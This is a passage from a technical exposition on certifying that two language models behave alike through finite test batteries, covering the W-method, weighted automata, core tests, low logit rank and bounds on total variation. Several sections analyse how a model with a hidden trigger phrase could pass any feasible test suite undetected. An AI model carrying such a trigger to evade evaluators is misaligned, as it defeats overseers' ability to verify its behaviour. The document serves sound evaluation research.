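With $d$ possible inputs, the number of tests is at most proportional to $n^2d^{\,e+1}$. This bound grows quadratically with the size of the specification, $n$, but exponentially with the number of extra states, $e$. The turnstile needs $3\cdot 2^e$ tests, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and about 3.1 million for twenty. Larrauri and Bloem note that later methods often produce smaller suites in practice, but none can improve on the W-method in the worst case.

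Moore's combination lock shows why a complete test suite can grow exponentially with the number of states. The lock's state records how many correct inputs it has received in a row, and a wrong input sends it back to the start. Until someone enters the whole combination, its outputs are the same as those of a machine that never opens. Yannakakis (2006), in lecture slides that credit Moore, gives the number of combinations as $d^{\,n-1}$ for a lock with $n$ states and $d$ possible inputs at each step. A tester has to try every combination to rule out such a lock, because a failed attempt gives no information about the others.

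With the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3 as inputs, a lock with a six-token combination has only seven states but about $4.5\times10^{30}$ possible combinations. Longer tests don't help much, since any six consecutive inputs try at most one combination. At a billion tokens per second, trying them all would take about 140 trillion years. (A language model with a hidden trigger phrase poses the same problem.)

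The tester also has to choose $e$, and Vaandrager and Melse argue that there is typically "no sensible way" to do this for a black box. Adding one yes-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They mention a model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, software that manages internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. One more such variable could add 55 states, and with $e = 55$ the factor $13^{56}$ alone is more than $10^{62}$.

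### Other assumptions about the faulty machines

A suite's *fault domain* is the class of machines it has to cover, which corresponds to our model class. Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on how deep the extra states lie. They assume that every state of the implementation can be reached by one of the sequences from part 1 of the W-method, followed by at most $r$ arbitrary inputs. For the TCP server and $r=2$, this allows machines with up to 9,309 states, whereas the classical guarantee with two extra states covers machines with at most 57.

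The W-method provides this stronger guarantee without extra tests. Vaandrager and Melse prove that its suite for $e=r$ is already complete for the new fault domain, as are the suites from two of its refinements, the Wp and HSI methods. Three other refinements do not have this property. One of them, SPYH, needs five tests for the turnstile with one extra state, compared with six for the W-method. But a faulty five-state turnstile, whose states all lie within one input of the two that part 1 reaches, passes those five tests. It fails "coin, push, coin, push", which is one of the W-method's six.

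The suite still grows exponentially with $r$, and it still misses a long combination lock because the lock's open state lies too deep. It is an open question whether real faults usually lie at shallow depth. Vaandrager and Melse point to an encouraging experiment by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who introduced bugs into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Complete suites found more of these bugs than random testing did, even when the faulty program lay outside the fault domain.

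Kruger and colleagues instead assume that only some inputs lead to new states. Their example is a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which, tea and espresso, have no effect in the tester's current model. Allowing for two extra states takes 112 tests. Leaving tea and espresso out of the continuations, except where they help tell states apart, reduces this to 12. The exponential factor remains, but with a smaller base. A tester cannot check the assumption on a black box, so Kruger and colleagues use these smaller suites mainly to find faults sooner. They switch between several suites based on which have found faults before.

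### Weighted automata

A language model gives each response a probability, so we need a version of the theory in which outputs are numbers. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2011), in *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata*, work with *weighted automata*. An automaton with $n$ states has a row vector $\alpha$, a column vector $\eta$, and an $n\times n$ matrix $M(\sigma)$ for every symbol $\sigma$. The weight of a word $w=\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_\ell$ is

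$$A(w)=\alpha\,M(\sigma_1)\cdots M(\sigma_\ell)\,\eta.$$

If $\alpha$ gives the probabilities of starting in each state, the matrices give the probabilities of moving between states, and $\eta$ marks the accepting states, then $A(w)$ is the probability of accepting $w$. We can think of $w$ as a prompt and $A(w)$ as the probability that a model answers "yes". With other vectors and matrices, $w$ can be a response and $A(w)$ its probability.

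If two weighted automata $B$ and $C$, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states, differ on any word, they differ on a word of length at most $n_1+n_2-1$. Kiefer and colleagues credit the underlying result to Tzeng. To prove it, we first combine $B$ and $C$ into a single automaton $A$ with $n=n_1+n_2$ states and weights $A(w)=B(w)-C(w)$, by placing their matrices in diagonal blocks and reversing the sign of $C$'s starting vector. We then have to show that if $A(w)=0$ for every word of length at most $n-1$, it is 0 for every word.

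Let $V_j$ be the space spanned by the vectors $\alpha M(w)$ for all words $w$ of length at most $j$. Each time $j$ increases by one, the space either gains at least one dimension or stays the same. Once it stays the same, it never grows again, because further symbols map it into itself. Its dimension starts at 1 (if $\alpha\neq0$) and cannot exceed $n$, so it stops growing by $j=n-1$. If all words of length up to $n-1$ have weight 0, then $\eta$ gives 0 on all of $V_{n-1}$, and hence on $\alpha M(w)$ for every word $w$. This is much like the first step for the W-method, with dimensions in place of states.

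The theorem limits the length of the words, but their number can still be enormous. Comparing two automata with ten states each requires words of up to 19 symbols, and Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{97}$ of them. If we know both sets of matrices, Tzeng's algorithm decides equality in polynomial time without this search. With only black-box access, we need further structure, such as the core tests of low-rank models. Kiefer and colleagues note that even with the matrices, no algorithm can decide in general whether one probabilistic automaton accepts every word with at least as high a probability as another. For two models described in this way, we could therefore decide whether they refuse equally often on every prompt, but not in general whether one refuses at least as often as the other on every prompt.

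The theorem also establishes exact equality only when the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose model A never refuses, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance after each prompt token of switching to a state in which it refuses. A has one state and B has two, so by the theorem they must differ on some prompt of at most two tokens. But B refuses such prompts at most about twice in a million runs. Even with two-token prompts, an evaluator would need about 1.5 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. B refuses a million-token prompt about 63% of the time. A tiny measured gap on all short prompts therefore gives no useful bound on the gap for long ones.

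### Effectful automata

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to a wider range of machines. "Effectful" here refers to *computational effects*, which are things a program does beyond computing a single next state, such as branching in several directions at once or attaching weights to its transitions. This differs from Jacobs and Westerbaan's use of "effect" to mean a test. The theory describes computational effects with *commutative monads*, a construction from category theory that specifies how to combine the outcomes of successive steps.

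The November 2026 paper works out two cases in full: non-deterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and automata with integer weights. Its main example is an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-from-last letter is "a". The non-deterministic version has four states, while an equivalent deterministic machine needs eight, one for each pattern of the last three letters. The new suite has 24 words. If the "a" must be 21st from the end, the non-deterministic automaton has 22 states and the suite has at most 1,452 words. The deterministic machine has more than two million states, all of which the ordinary W-method has to reach.

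Part 1 of the ordinary method needs a word for each state. This method needs fewer words because a set of states counts as reached if it is a union of sets that other words reach. For integer weights, sums and differences of reached configurations also count. The tradeoff is that the suite covers a different class of faulty machines. As in the work of Vaandrager and Melse, this class depends on what the chosen words can reach. Among deterministic machines, it includes only small ones.

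Probabilistic automata fit the general framework, but Kocsis and colleagues say these automata need more analysis, because the suite requires the exact output distribution for each test and a tester usually has only samples. Even for non-deterministic automata, the tester must know whether *any* run accepts a word, and one run does not settle that. Evaluators of language models would face both difficulties, so the paper does not yet give them a usable certificate.

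### What could justify a bound for a language model?

A finite context window bounds the number of states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats each possible content of the window as a state, so a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens has on the order of $T^K$ states. For GPT-3, the table of transition probabilities between them has about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries. This bound is correct but too large to help with testing. Under the theorem on weighted automata, the shortest string on which two such models differ could have more than $10^{9600}$ tokens, although their windows hold only 2,048. Running every prompt that fits in the window would give the same guarantee, and that is already impossible.

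Excluding gibberish from these contents still leaves too many to test. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts at about $Tb^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of plausible next tokens at a typical point. Even if $b$ were only 2, GPT-3's window would have about $10^{621}$ meaningful contexts. Users can also send nonsense strings, which the estimate leaves out, and a model's behaviour on ordinary text may not predict its response to them.

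The size of a model's memory also bounds its number of states. A recurrent neural network summarises everything it has read as a fixed-length list of $D$ numbers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that if each number has $b$ bits, the network has at most $2^{bD}$ states. For a thousand 16-bit numbers, this bound is about $10^{4816}$.

Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, that accepts or rejects strings. They prove that an equivalent finite automaton always exists but may need a number of states doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Some small transformers accept only strings of doubly exponential length, so no short test would distinguish them from a transformer that rejects everything. Deciding whether two given transformers are equivalent is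 EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it intractable in general even with full access to the weights. These are worst cases, and a real context window would cut off strings of that length. Trained models may be much simpler, but a certificate would require evidence that they are.

Even ordinary abilities require a model to have many states. A model that can repeat any 100-token passage must be in a different state after reading each one, or it would give the same answer to two of them. With Llama 3's vocabulary, that takes more than $10^{510}$ states. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while models with a fixed-size memory are limited at this task. In its experiments, pretrained transformers were also much better than fixed-memory models at copying and retrieving text from the context.

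A W-method suite needs more than $10^{510}$ tests even when the two models have the same design and neither has many more states than the other. Setting the number of extra states to $e=0$ removes the exponential growth from the continuations, but the suite must still reach every state of the specification.

A certificate might still be possible if a much smaller automaton approximates the model well enough. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) attempt this for single-layer transformers in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, but real models have dozens of layers. Their construction evaluates the model on every string up to a chosen length, so the number of evaluations grows exponentially with that length. To support a certificate, an approximation would also need an error bound that covers the strings that were not evaluated.

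Complete suites are more realistic for the software around a model. The part of an agent's harness that decides when a tool call needs approval could be a deterministic program with a few dozen states, which its developer can count by reading the code. Larrauri and Bloem also show how to use knowledge of neighbouring components when only one part of a system is a black box, and they tested their method on combined systems with up to a thousand states. A complete suite could certify the approval rules, but it would not show which tool calls the model makes.

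## Models of bounded dimension: parameter counts, core tests and low logit rank

A language model has far too many states to test, but its behaviour may depend on a much smaller number of continuous quantities, such as its weights. The theorem on weighted automata used this idea, since its bound came from the dimension of a vector space. A bound on dimension can also make a finite battery separating for richer classes of models, at least if the evaluator can measure pass rates exactly.

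### One more than twice the number of parameters

Sontag, in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*, considers a system with $r$ unknown parameters. Under a condition explained below, $2r+1$ randomly chosen experiments distinguish every two parameter settings that any experiment could distinguish. The question came from cell biology, where experimenters can control only a few things, such as the dose of a hormone. One example is a cell that makes an enzyme. It has five unknowns: the starting amounts of the enzyme and its messenger RNA, the rates at which the two decay, and the strength of a feedback loop. Measuring the RNA at 11 random times is enough to separate any two settings that produce different RNA curves. (Infinitely many settings keep the RNA at the same constant level, and no number of RNA measurements can separate those.)

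For a language model, the parameters would be the weights, an experiment would be a test with its prompt, and the result would be the pass rate. Let $\beta(x,u)$ be the result of experiment $u$ under parameter setting $x$. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and sines are analytic. If an analytic function on a connected space is zero on some region, however small, it is zero everywhere.

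The proof counts dimensions. Suppose it takes $c$ numbers to describe an experiment, and the battery has $m$ experiments.

1. A pair of parameter settings has $2r$ dimensions.
2. For a pair that some experiment distinguishes, the difference $\beta(x_1,u)-\beta(x_2,u)$ is an analytic function of $u$ that is not zero everywhere. Its zeros, the experiments that miss the pair, have dimension at most $c-1$, like a curve in a plane.
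3. A battery misses the pair only if all $m$ experiments lie in that set, which leaves at most $m(c-1)$ dimensions.
4. The batteries that miss at least one pair therefore have at most $2r+m(c-1)=mc-(m-2r)$ dimensions, out of $mc$ for all batteries.

With $m=2r+1$, the bad batteries are at least one dimension short, and a random battery is bad with probability zero.

Sontag also shows that $2r+1$ cannot be lowered in general. For $r=1$, suppose an experimenter chooses a number $\lambda$ and observes

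$$\cos a+\lambda\sin a+\lambda^2e^a\sin 2a,$$

where $a>0$ is the unknown parameter. For any two values of $\lambda$, there are two settings of $a$ that agree on both and differ at some third value.

An evaluator who already knows one of the two models can use fewer experiments. Only the other model's $r$ parameters vary, so the same count gives $r+1$. If a provider runs known weights and the only unknowns are three continuous sampling settings, four experiments are enough. For two unknown models with $10^{11}$ weights each, the theorem gives about $2\times10^{11}$ experiments. That is far fewer than the $10^{1277}$ tests that arbitrary distributions would require, but it still means measuring about two numbers for each weight in one model.

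### Exact results and discrete prompts

The theorem guarantees that two distinguishable settings give different results somewhere in the battery, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. Sontag assumes error-free measurements, which is a very strong assumption. Suppose, for example, that the weights are 16-bit numbers, so that $10^{11}$ of them have $2^{1.6\times10^{12}}$ possible settings, and that every possible response to one fixed prompt gets a random grade between 0 and 1. Any two different output distributions have zero chance of exactly equal pass rates on this test. There are finitely many pairs, so this single test separates all the models that differ on the prompt. But with so many pass rates between 0 and 1, some may agree to hundreds of billions of decimal places.

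The theorem also fails if $\beta$ is merely smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. Sontag's counterexample has one parameter $x$ and one control $u$. The result is zero when $u\le x$ and moves smoothly away from zero once $u$ exceeds $x$. Any two values of $x$ can be distinguished by choosing a $u$ between them, but every finite battery has a largest $u$, and all values of $x$ above it give only zeros. A finite battery can miss a hidden trigger in much the same way. Some components of real networks are not even smooth: the widely used ReLU function has a kink at zero, and models that route each token to a few "experts" switch abruptly from one to another.

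The dimension count also needs experiments that vary continuously, but prompts are separate strings. With a discrete set of prompts, even a one-parameter family can require testing every prompt. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with one test each. For each prompt $i$, choose two parameter settings $a_i$ and $b_i$, with all $2N$ settings distinct. We can then find polynomial pass rates, one polynomial per prompt, such that $a_i$ and $b_i$ give equal pass rates on every prompt except $i$. Polynomials are analytic, so this family meets the theorem's condition on the parameter, but a battery that omits prompt $i$ cannot distinguish $a_i$ from $b_i$.

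The evaluator can avoid this problem by varying the grades instead of the prompt, as in the random test above. A pass rate is linear in the grades, so on a single prompt the theorem applies to any network whose output probabilities are analytic in its weights. Each test could cover all prompts by drawing its prompt at random from the whole set, but if two models differ on only one prompt in $10^{100}$, their pass rates would differ by at most $10^{-100}$.

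### Core tests

Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, use a different measure of dimension that does not refer to parameters. Their systems receive actions and return observations, as a chatbot receives messages and returns replies. A *history* $h$ is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A test $t$, in their sense, is a sequence of further actions and observations, and $p(t\mid h)$ is the probability, given $h$, of getting those observations if those actions are taken. In our terms, this is the pass rate of a yes-no test that only one particular sequence of replies passes.

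These probabilities form an infinite matrix with a row for every history and a column for every test. If its rank is $k$, we can choose $k$ columns such that every other column is a weighted sum of them. The tests for these columns are the *core tests* $q_1,\dots,q_k$, and for every history

$$p(t\mid h)=\sum_{j=1}^k m_{t,j}\,p(q_j\mid h).$$

The weights $m_{t,j}$ depend on the test but not on the history, so the $k$ core probabilities contain all the information about the past needed to predict the future.

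Consider a model that can only write "yes" (Y) or "no" (N), over and over. At the start, it secretly adopts one of two personas with equal probability. One says "yes" 80% of the time and the other 20%, independently at each step. A few entries of the matrix are:

| History | Y | N | YY | YN | NY | NN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
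| Y | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| N | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The rank is 2, with Y and N as core tests. In every row, the YY entry is 0.84 times the Y entry minus 0.16 times the N entry. For example, after one "yes" it is $0.84(0.68)-0.16(0.32)=0.52$. The same weights give the rule for updating the core tests. If the probability of "yes" is $s$, then after another "yes" it becomes

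$$\frac{p(\mathrm{YY}\mid h)}{p(\mathrm{Y}\mid h)}=\frac{0.84s-0.16(1-s)}{s}=1-\frac{0.16}{s},$$

which takes 0.50 to 0.68 and then to about 0.765.

This value can keep changing forever, so the model has infinitely many states in the sense of a finite state machine, yet two numbers describe each one. Singh and colleagues prove that a system with $k$ hidden states always has rank at most $k$. The converse fails, since there is a system of rank 3 that no finite number of hidden states can reproduce.

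Two systems can agree on the core tests and still differ, because each has its own weights. A fair coin also gives Y and N probability 0.50 at the start, but it gives YY 0.25 instead of 0.34. An evaluator therefore has to compare the update rules as well. For a known reference of rank $k$, this takes finitely many measurements. The evaluator chooses $k$ histories, including the empty one, whose rows span all the others. They measure the core tests after each of these histories, and again after adding each possible next action and observation, along with the probability of that observation. If another system has rank at most $k$ and gives the same values, the equations for its weights are the same and have only one solution, so the two systems agree on sequences of every length.

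Six probabilities are enough to distinguish the persona example from every other system of rank at most 2: 0.26 for YYY, 0.08 each for YYN, YNY and YNN, 0.16 for NY, and 0.34 for NN. In general, a battery for systems of rank at most $k$ needs roughly $k^2$ measurements for every possible next step. For a rank of 1,000 and Llama 3's vocabulary, that is about $1.3\times10^{11}$ measurements. Solving the equations can also greatly amplify measurement errors.

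### Low rank in the logits

Language models do not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that if we sample several histories from a model, the continuations likely after one are almost never likely after another. The rows of the matrix then hardly overlap, so none is close to a weighted sum of the others. For example, if a model writes $n$ random bits and then repeats them, each of the $2^n$ histories has its own single continuation, so the rank is at least $2^n$, about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits.

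The rank can be much lower if we take logarithms. Models compute a score called a *logit* for each possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In their October 2025 paper, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, define the logit of token $z$ after text $h$ as

$$L(z\mid h)=\log P(z\mid h)-\frac1V\sum_{z'}\log P(z'\mid h),$$

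where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a token $z$. The entry is $L(z\mid hf)$, the logit of $z$ when $f$ follows $h$. A full row contains all the information needed to generate continuations of $h$. The model that repeats 100 random bits needs a rank of only 101 here, up to an arbitrarily small error in total variation (TV). Its state can store the bits, and the logit at each position of the copy is a linear function of the stored bit.

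The single-token matrix, whose only future is the empty one, has low rank by design because the network's last layer computes all the logits from a much shorter list of numbers. But this does not limit the rank of the extended matrix, which includes longer futures. Golowich and colleagues show that the extended matrix's rank can grow exponentially with the length of the text even if the single-token matrix has rank 1.

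They therefore measured it using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. They kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future, since the full matrix would have about $10^{13}$ entries. They then computed the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how much each further dimension contributes. These fell roughly as a power law, with the $i$-th value proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. For OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, $\alpha$ was about 0.536. It was also slightly above one half for most of the other combinations of models and data. The other models included small Llama and Gemma models and Mamba, which has a different architecture, and the other data included code, mathematics and scientific papers.

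If $\alpha$ stays above one half, a fixed rank is enough to achieve any given relative error, however large the matrix becomes. Below one half, the rank needed for small enough errors grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had $\alpha\approx0.374$, so the low rank comes from training.

The fitted exponent, $\alpha=0.536$, is only slightly above one half. The relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation therefore falls only as $r^{-0.036}$, and halving it takes a rank about 230 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same power law in submatrices with up to 16 times fewer entries, which is their main reason to expect it to continue. But they mention that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow. If it drops below one half, no fixed rank will be enough.

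In an experiment with a more encouraging result for evaluators, they looked for weighted sums of histories that approximately cancel across all the futures in the sample, then replaced those futures with randomly shuffled tokens. Largely the same relations held, so measurements on one set of futures are informative about very different ones. But different trained models also shared many of these relations, so finding the same relations in two models is only weak evidence that the models are close.

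### Learning a model from its logits

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most $d$ at every position in the text if and only if an *input-switched affine network* with a state of $d$ numbers reproduces it exactly. This is a simple kind of recurrent network. One matrix turns the state into logits, the network samples a token from them, and another matrix, which depends on that token, turns the state into the next one. Both matrices can change with the position.

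The proof resembles the argument for core tests. At each position, some $d$ histories have rows that span all the others. The current history's row is a weighted sum of these $d$ rows, and the weights serve as the state. Appending a token changes the weights linearly. Conversely, in such a network every logit after $h$ is a linear function of the $d$ numbers in the state, so the rank is at most $d$. The finite battery for core tests also works here, with logits in place of probabilities and separate measurements for each position.

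Ordinary samples may not be enough to learn such a model, even when $d=2$. Suppose a model writes random bits, followed by one last bit that usually gives the parity of a secret subset of them. All that matters about the bits so far is whether the number of 1s in the subset is even or odd, so the matrix has at most two different rows. But recovering the secret from samples is a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. (An evaluator who knows the reference model's secret can test for it directly.)

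Golowich and colleagues therefore assume *logit queries*, in which the learner can submit any text and receive the next-token logits. Their algorithm keeps a list of histories and a list of futures for each position. In each round it samples many texts from the model and checks whether any of them, or any one-token extension of a listed item, increases the rank of the matrix. If so, it adds the new history and future to the lists. For texts of $\ell$ tokens, the algorithm stops after at most $d\ell$ rounds, because the rank cannot exceed $d$ at any position. The expected TV between the model and the learned network is then at most $\varepsilon$, and the number of queries is polynomial in $d$, $V$, $\ell$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For $d=1{,}000$, $\ell=250$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 1.7 million sampled texts per position in each round.

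An evaluator could learn two models in this way and compare the resulting networks. By the triangle inequality, the TV between the models is at most the TV between the networks plus the two learning errors. If the low rank is exact, this bound is a certificate, but it covers only text that the models themselves generate. Golowich and colleagues note that some of the rank "could arise from some very rare sequences" that no algorithm will find by sampling.

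The assumption of exact low rank is also false for real models, and the December 2025 paper weakens it. A model has *$\varepsilon$-approximate logit rank* $d$ if matrices of rank $d$ match its logits to within $\varepsilon$ on average. The average is over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own text, with a random final token on each. On 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures from OLMo2-1b, the average error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, and using half or a quarter of the matrix gave nearly the same result.

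Golowich and colleagues prove that logit queries are still enough to learn such a model to within a small TV distance if the average error is small enough. The guarantee is meaningful only if this error is below about $d^{-9.5}$. At rank 500 this is $2\times10^{-26}$, whereas $d^{-0.1}$ is about 0.5. The full condition also depends on the text length and vocabulary size. For 250 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary, the error must be below roughly $10^{-120}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. These exponents come from the proof and may be far from the best possible. Whether the condition needs to depend on $d$ at all is an open problem.

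The method can do better in practice than the theorem suggests. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 approximation of TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The approximation's text was readable but contained odd phrases, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Approximate rank as a basis for a certificate

A certificate needs an upper bound on the rank, but a sample can only give a lower bound, because adding rows and columns to a matrix never reduces its rank. A good low-rank fit to a sample does not establish an upper bound either. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fits logits of rank 2,560 to the frequencies of next tokens after given contexts in real text. On the sampled contexts, the fit matched these frequencies much more closely than even the largest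 trained model in the study did, but the paper leaves open whether this would hold with more contexts.

Suppose a copy of a model behaves differently only after a trigger phrase that occurs in one history in a billion. A sample of 10,000 histories has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of including the trigger. Even if every logit after the trigger changes by 20, the average change over all histories is $2\times10^{-8}$. The copy and the original would almost certainly give the same measured rank and power law, although their worst-prompt TV may be 1.

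An upper bound on logit rank that the evaluator knows for certain would rule this out. If both models have logit rank at most $d$ and the measured histories already span $d$ dimensions in the reference, then the row for any history containing the trigger is a weighted sum of measured rows. The battery fixes the weights, so the copy cannot behave differently on those histories. The model's design could provide such a bound. For instance, Golowich and colleagues show that a network with a single linear state-space layer has a logit rank only slightly larger than the size of its state and outputs. Practical models have nonlinear steps between their layers, so this bound does not apply to them.

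When the matrix has only approximately low rank, two models can also differ in the part that the approximation leaves out. If their logits differ by at most $\delta$ at every step, the TV is at most $\delta$ for each token and at most $250\delta$ for a 250-token response. Certifying a TV of 0.01 with this bound therefore requires $\delta=0.00004$. A bound on the average error is weaker than this requirement, which applies at every step. Even the measured average error falls with rank $d$ only as $d^{-0.1}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a rank $10^{10}$ times as large.

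Sampled histories can support a claim about averages. If an evaluator independently draws 10,000 fresh histories and finds the two models' next-token distributions within the tolerance on all of them, then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of histories from the same source would fail that check. But this calculation compares the two models' logits directly and does not require either model to have low rank.

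## How much total variation a small battery distance leaves open

Because of sampling error, evaluators need a limit on how different two models can be when their pass rates are *nearly* equal. Even a separating battery may give almost no limit.

### The constant C

For a given battery and model class $\mathcal M$, let $C$ be the largest ratio of total variation distance (TV) to battery distance:

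$$C=\sup\left\{\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\max_i|p_i-q_i|}\;:\;P,Q\in\mathcal M,\ P\neq Q\right\}.$$

We count the ratio as infinite if two different models have equal pass rates. If $C$ is finite, the battery gives the certificate

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;C\times(\text{largest measured gap}+\text{sampling error}).$$

TV never exceeds 1, so this tells us nothing unless the sum in brackets is below $1/C$.

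When the class contains every distribution on a finite set of responses, $C$ is finite for every separating battery. To prove this, write $h=P-Q$. Both distances depend only on $h$ and scale in proportion to it, so we need only consider those $h$ with TV exactly 1. These form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, and the battery distance is continuous, so it has a smallest value $\lambda$ on this set. If $\lambda$ were 0, the battery would fail to separate two different distributions, so $\lambda>0$ and $C=1/\lambda$. The certificate is also the best possible for this class, because mixing the two distributions that attain $\lambda$ gives pairs with every smaller TV and the same ratio of TV to battery distance.

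The proof requires a class that contains all distributions, or at least a class that isn't curved. Suppose a model with parameter $\theta$ between 0 and one half gives response $a$ with probability $\theta$, $b$ with probability $\theta^2$, and $c$ otherwise. One test that passes only $b$ separates this class, since its pass rate is $\theta^2$. But the models with parameters 0 and $\theta$ have a TV of $\theta+\theta^2$ and a gap of only $\theta^2$. The ratio is $1+1/\theta$, which grows without bound as $\theta$ approaches 0, so $C$ is infinite. A small gap $d$ still implies a small TV here, but the bound is $\sqrt d+d$, so a gap of 0.0001 allows a TV of 0.0101. Families of models with few parameters or low logit rank are generally curved too, and a battery can separate such a family and still have an infinite $C$.

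### A grader that is almost a coin flip

Even with three responses and no curvature, $C$ can be as large as we like. Let test 1 pass only $a$, and let test 2 be a noisy grader that barely responds to the difference between $b$ and the other two:

| Response | Test 1 | Test 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 + η |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

The gap on test 1 is $|h_a|$. On test 2, the 0.5 common to all responses cancels and leaves a gap of $\eta|h_b|$. The battery is separating, because if both gaps are 0, then $h_a$ and $h_b$ are 0, and so is $h_c$, since the three add up to zero.

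If both gaps are at most $d$, we get $|h_a|\le d$ and $|h_b|\le d/\eta$, and therefore $|h_c|\le d+d/\eta$. With three responses, TV is the largest of these three absolute values. All the bounds can hold with equality at once, so

$$C=1+\frac1\eta.$$

For $\eta=0.01$ this is 101. A model that always gives $b$ and a model that always gives $c$ both have a pass rate of 0 on test 1, and they have pass rates of 0.51 and 0.50 on test 2. The largest gap between their pass rates is 0.01, but the total variation distance between their output distributions is 1.

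To certify a total variation of at most 0.1 with this battery, an evaluator must show that the battery distance is below 0.00099. By the Hoeffding bound, that takes about 3.06 million responses per test from each model, even if the measured gaps are zero. With a clean grader that passes only $b$, the gaps are the same as at $\eta=1$, so $C=2$ and about 1,200 responses are enough. The required sample size grows with the square of $C$.

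If the grader's readings are independent, the evaluator can also reduce $C$ by grading each response many times. Suppose test 2 takes 10,000 readings of each response and passes it if more than 5,050 are favourable. The test passes $b$ about 84% of the time and the others about 16%, so $C$ falls to about 2.5. About 1,800 responses from each model are then enough, but grading them takes 18 million readings per model.

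$C$ describes the worst pair in the class, so an evaluator who knows one of the models can often get a tighter bound on TV. If the reference model always gives $a$, its TV from any other model equals the gap on test 1, however bad the second grader is. If the reference gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gaps of 0.01 allow a TV as large as 0.31. The worst alternative moves all of $b$'s probability, and 0.01 of $a$'s, to $c$.

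### How C grows with the number of responses

$C$ can be large even when the graders are perfect. Suppose there are $N$ possible responses, with $N$ even, and a perfect yes-no test for each. TV equals $P$'s total excess over the other distribution on the responses where $P$ is larger, and also its total shortfall on the rest. One of these two sets has at most $N/2$ members, so TV is at most $N/2$ times the largest gap on any single test. The earlier example, with one distribution uniform on a million responses and the other uniform on half of them, reaches this limit, so $C$ is 500,000 when $N$ is one million.

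Other tests give a much smaller $C$. If the responses are strings of $L$ bits, so that $N=2^L$, we can use one test for each non-empty set of positions, which passes a string if it has an even number of 1s in those positions. The squares of the $N-1$ gaps add up to $\tfrac N4\sum_y h(y)^2$, and $\sum_y h(y)^2$ is at least $4\,\mathrm{TV}^2/N$. The largest gap is therefore at least $\mathrm{TV}/\sqrt N$, and $C$ is at most $\sqrt N$. For 20 bits, this bound is 1,024, compared with 524,288 for the single-response tests.

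A small constant $C$ requires an enormous battery. Suppose we divide the $N$ responses into pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which member goes to $P$ and which to $Q$. Let each model be uniform on its half, so that their TV is 1. The gap on any given test is the absolute value of an average of $N/2$ independent terms between −1 and 1, each with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap is at least $s$ with probability at most $2e^{-s^2N/4}$. So if a battery has fewer than $\tfrac12e^{s^2N/4}$ tests, some pair of models built this way has a gap below $s$ on all of them. For a million responses, getting $C$ down to 10 takes more than $10^{1085}$ tests.

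These bad pairs spread their probability over many responses. If two models assign different probabilities to at most $k$ responses, the calculation for the bit-string tests gives $\sqrt k$ in place of $\sqrt N$. If each model gives only 50 different responses, the two differ on at most 100, so TV is at most ten times the battery distance, however many other responses are possible.

### Restricted measurements in quantum theory

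Physicists have studied this constant in the most detail, because in the laboratory they often cannot make every measurement that quantum theory allows. Matthews, Wehner and Winter (2008), in *Distinguishability of quantum states under restricted families of measurements*, consider a quantum version of the earlier guessing game, in which the guesser measures a state instead of reading a response. The guesser is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\beta$, where $\beta$ is the *bias*. The best bias is the trace distance when all measurements are available, but it may be smaller when only a restricted family is.

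The restricted bias defines a norm (a distance that is zero only for equal states) exactly when the family is separating. In finite dimensions, a separating family has a constant $\lambda>0$ such that the restricted bias is always at least $\lambda$ times the trace distance. The argument is the same as for finite sets of responses, and $1/\lambda$ is our $C$.

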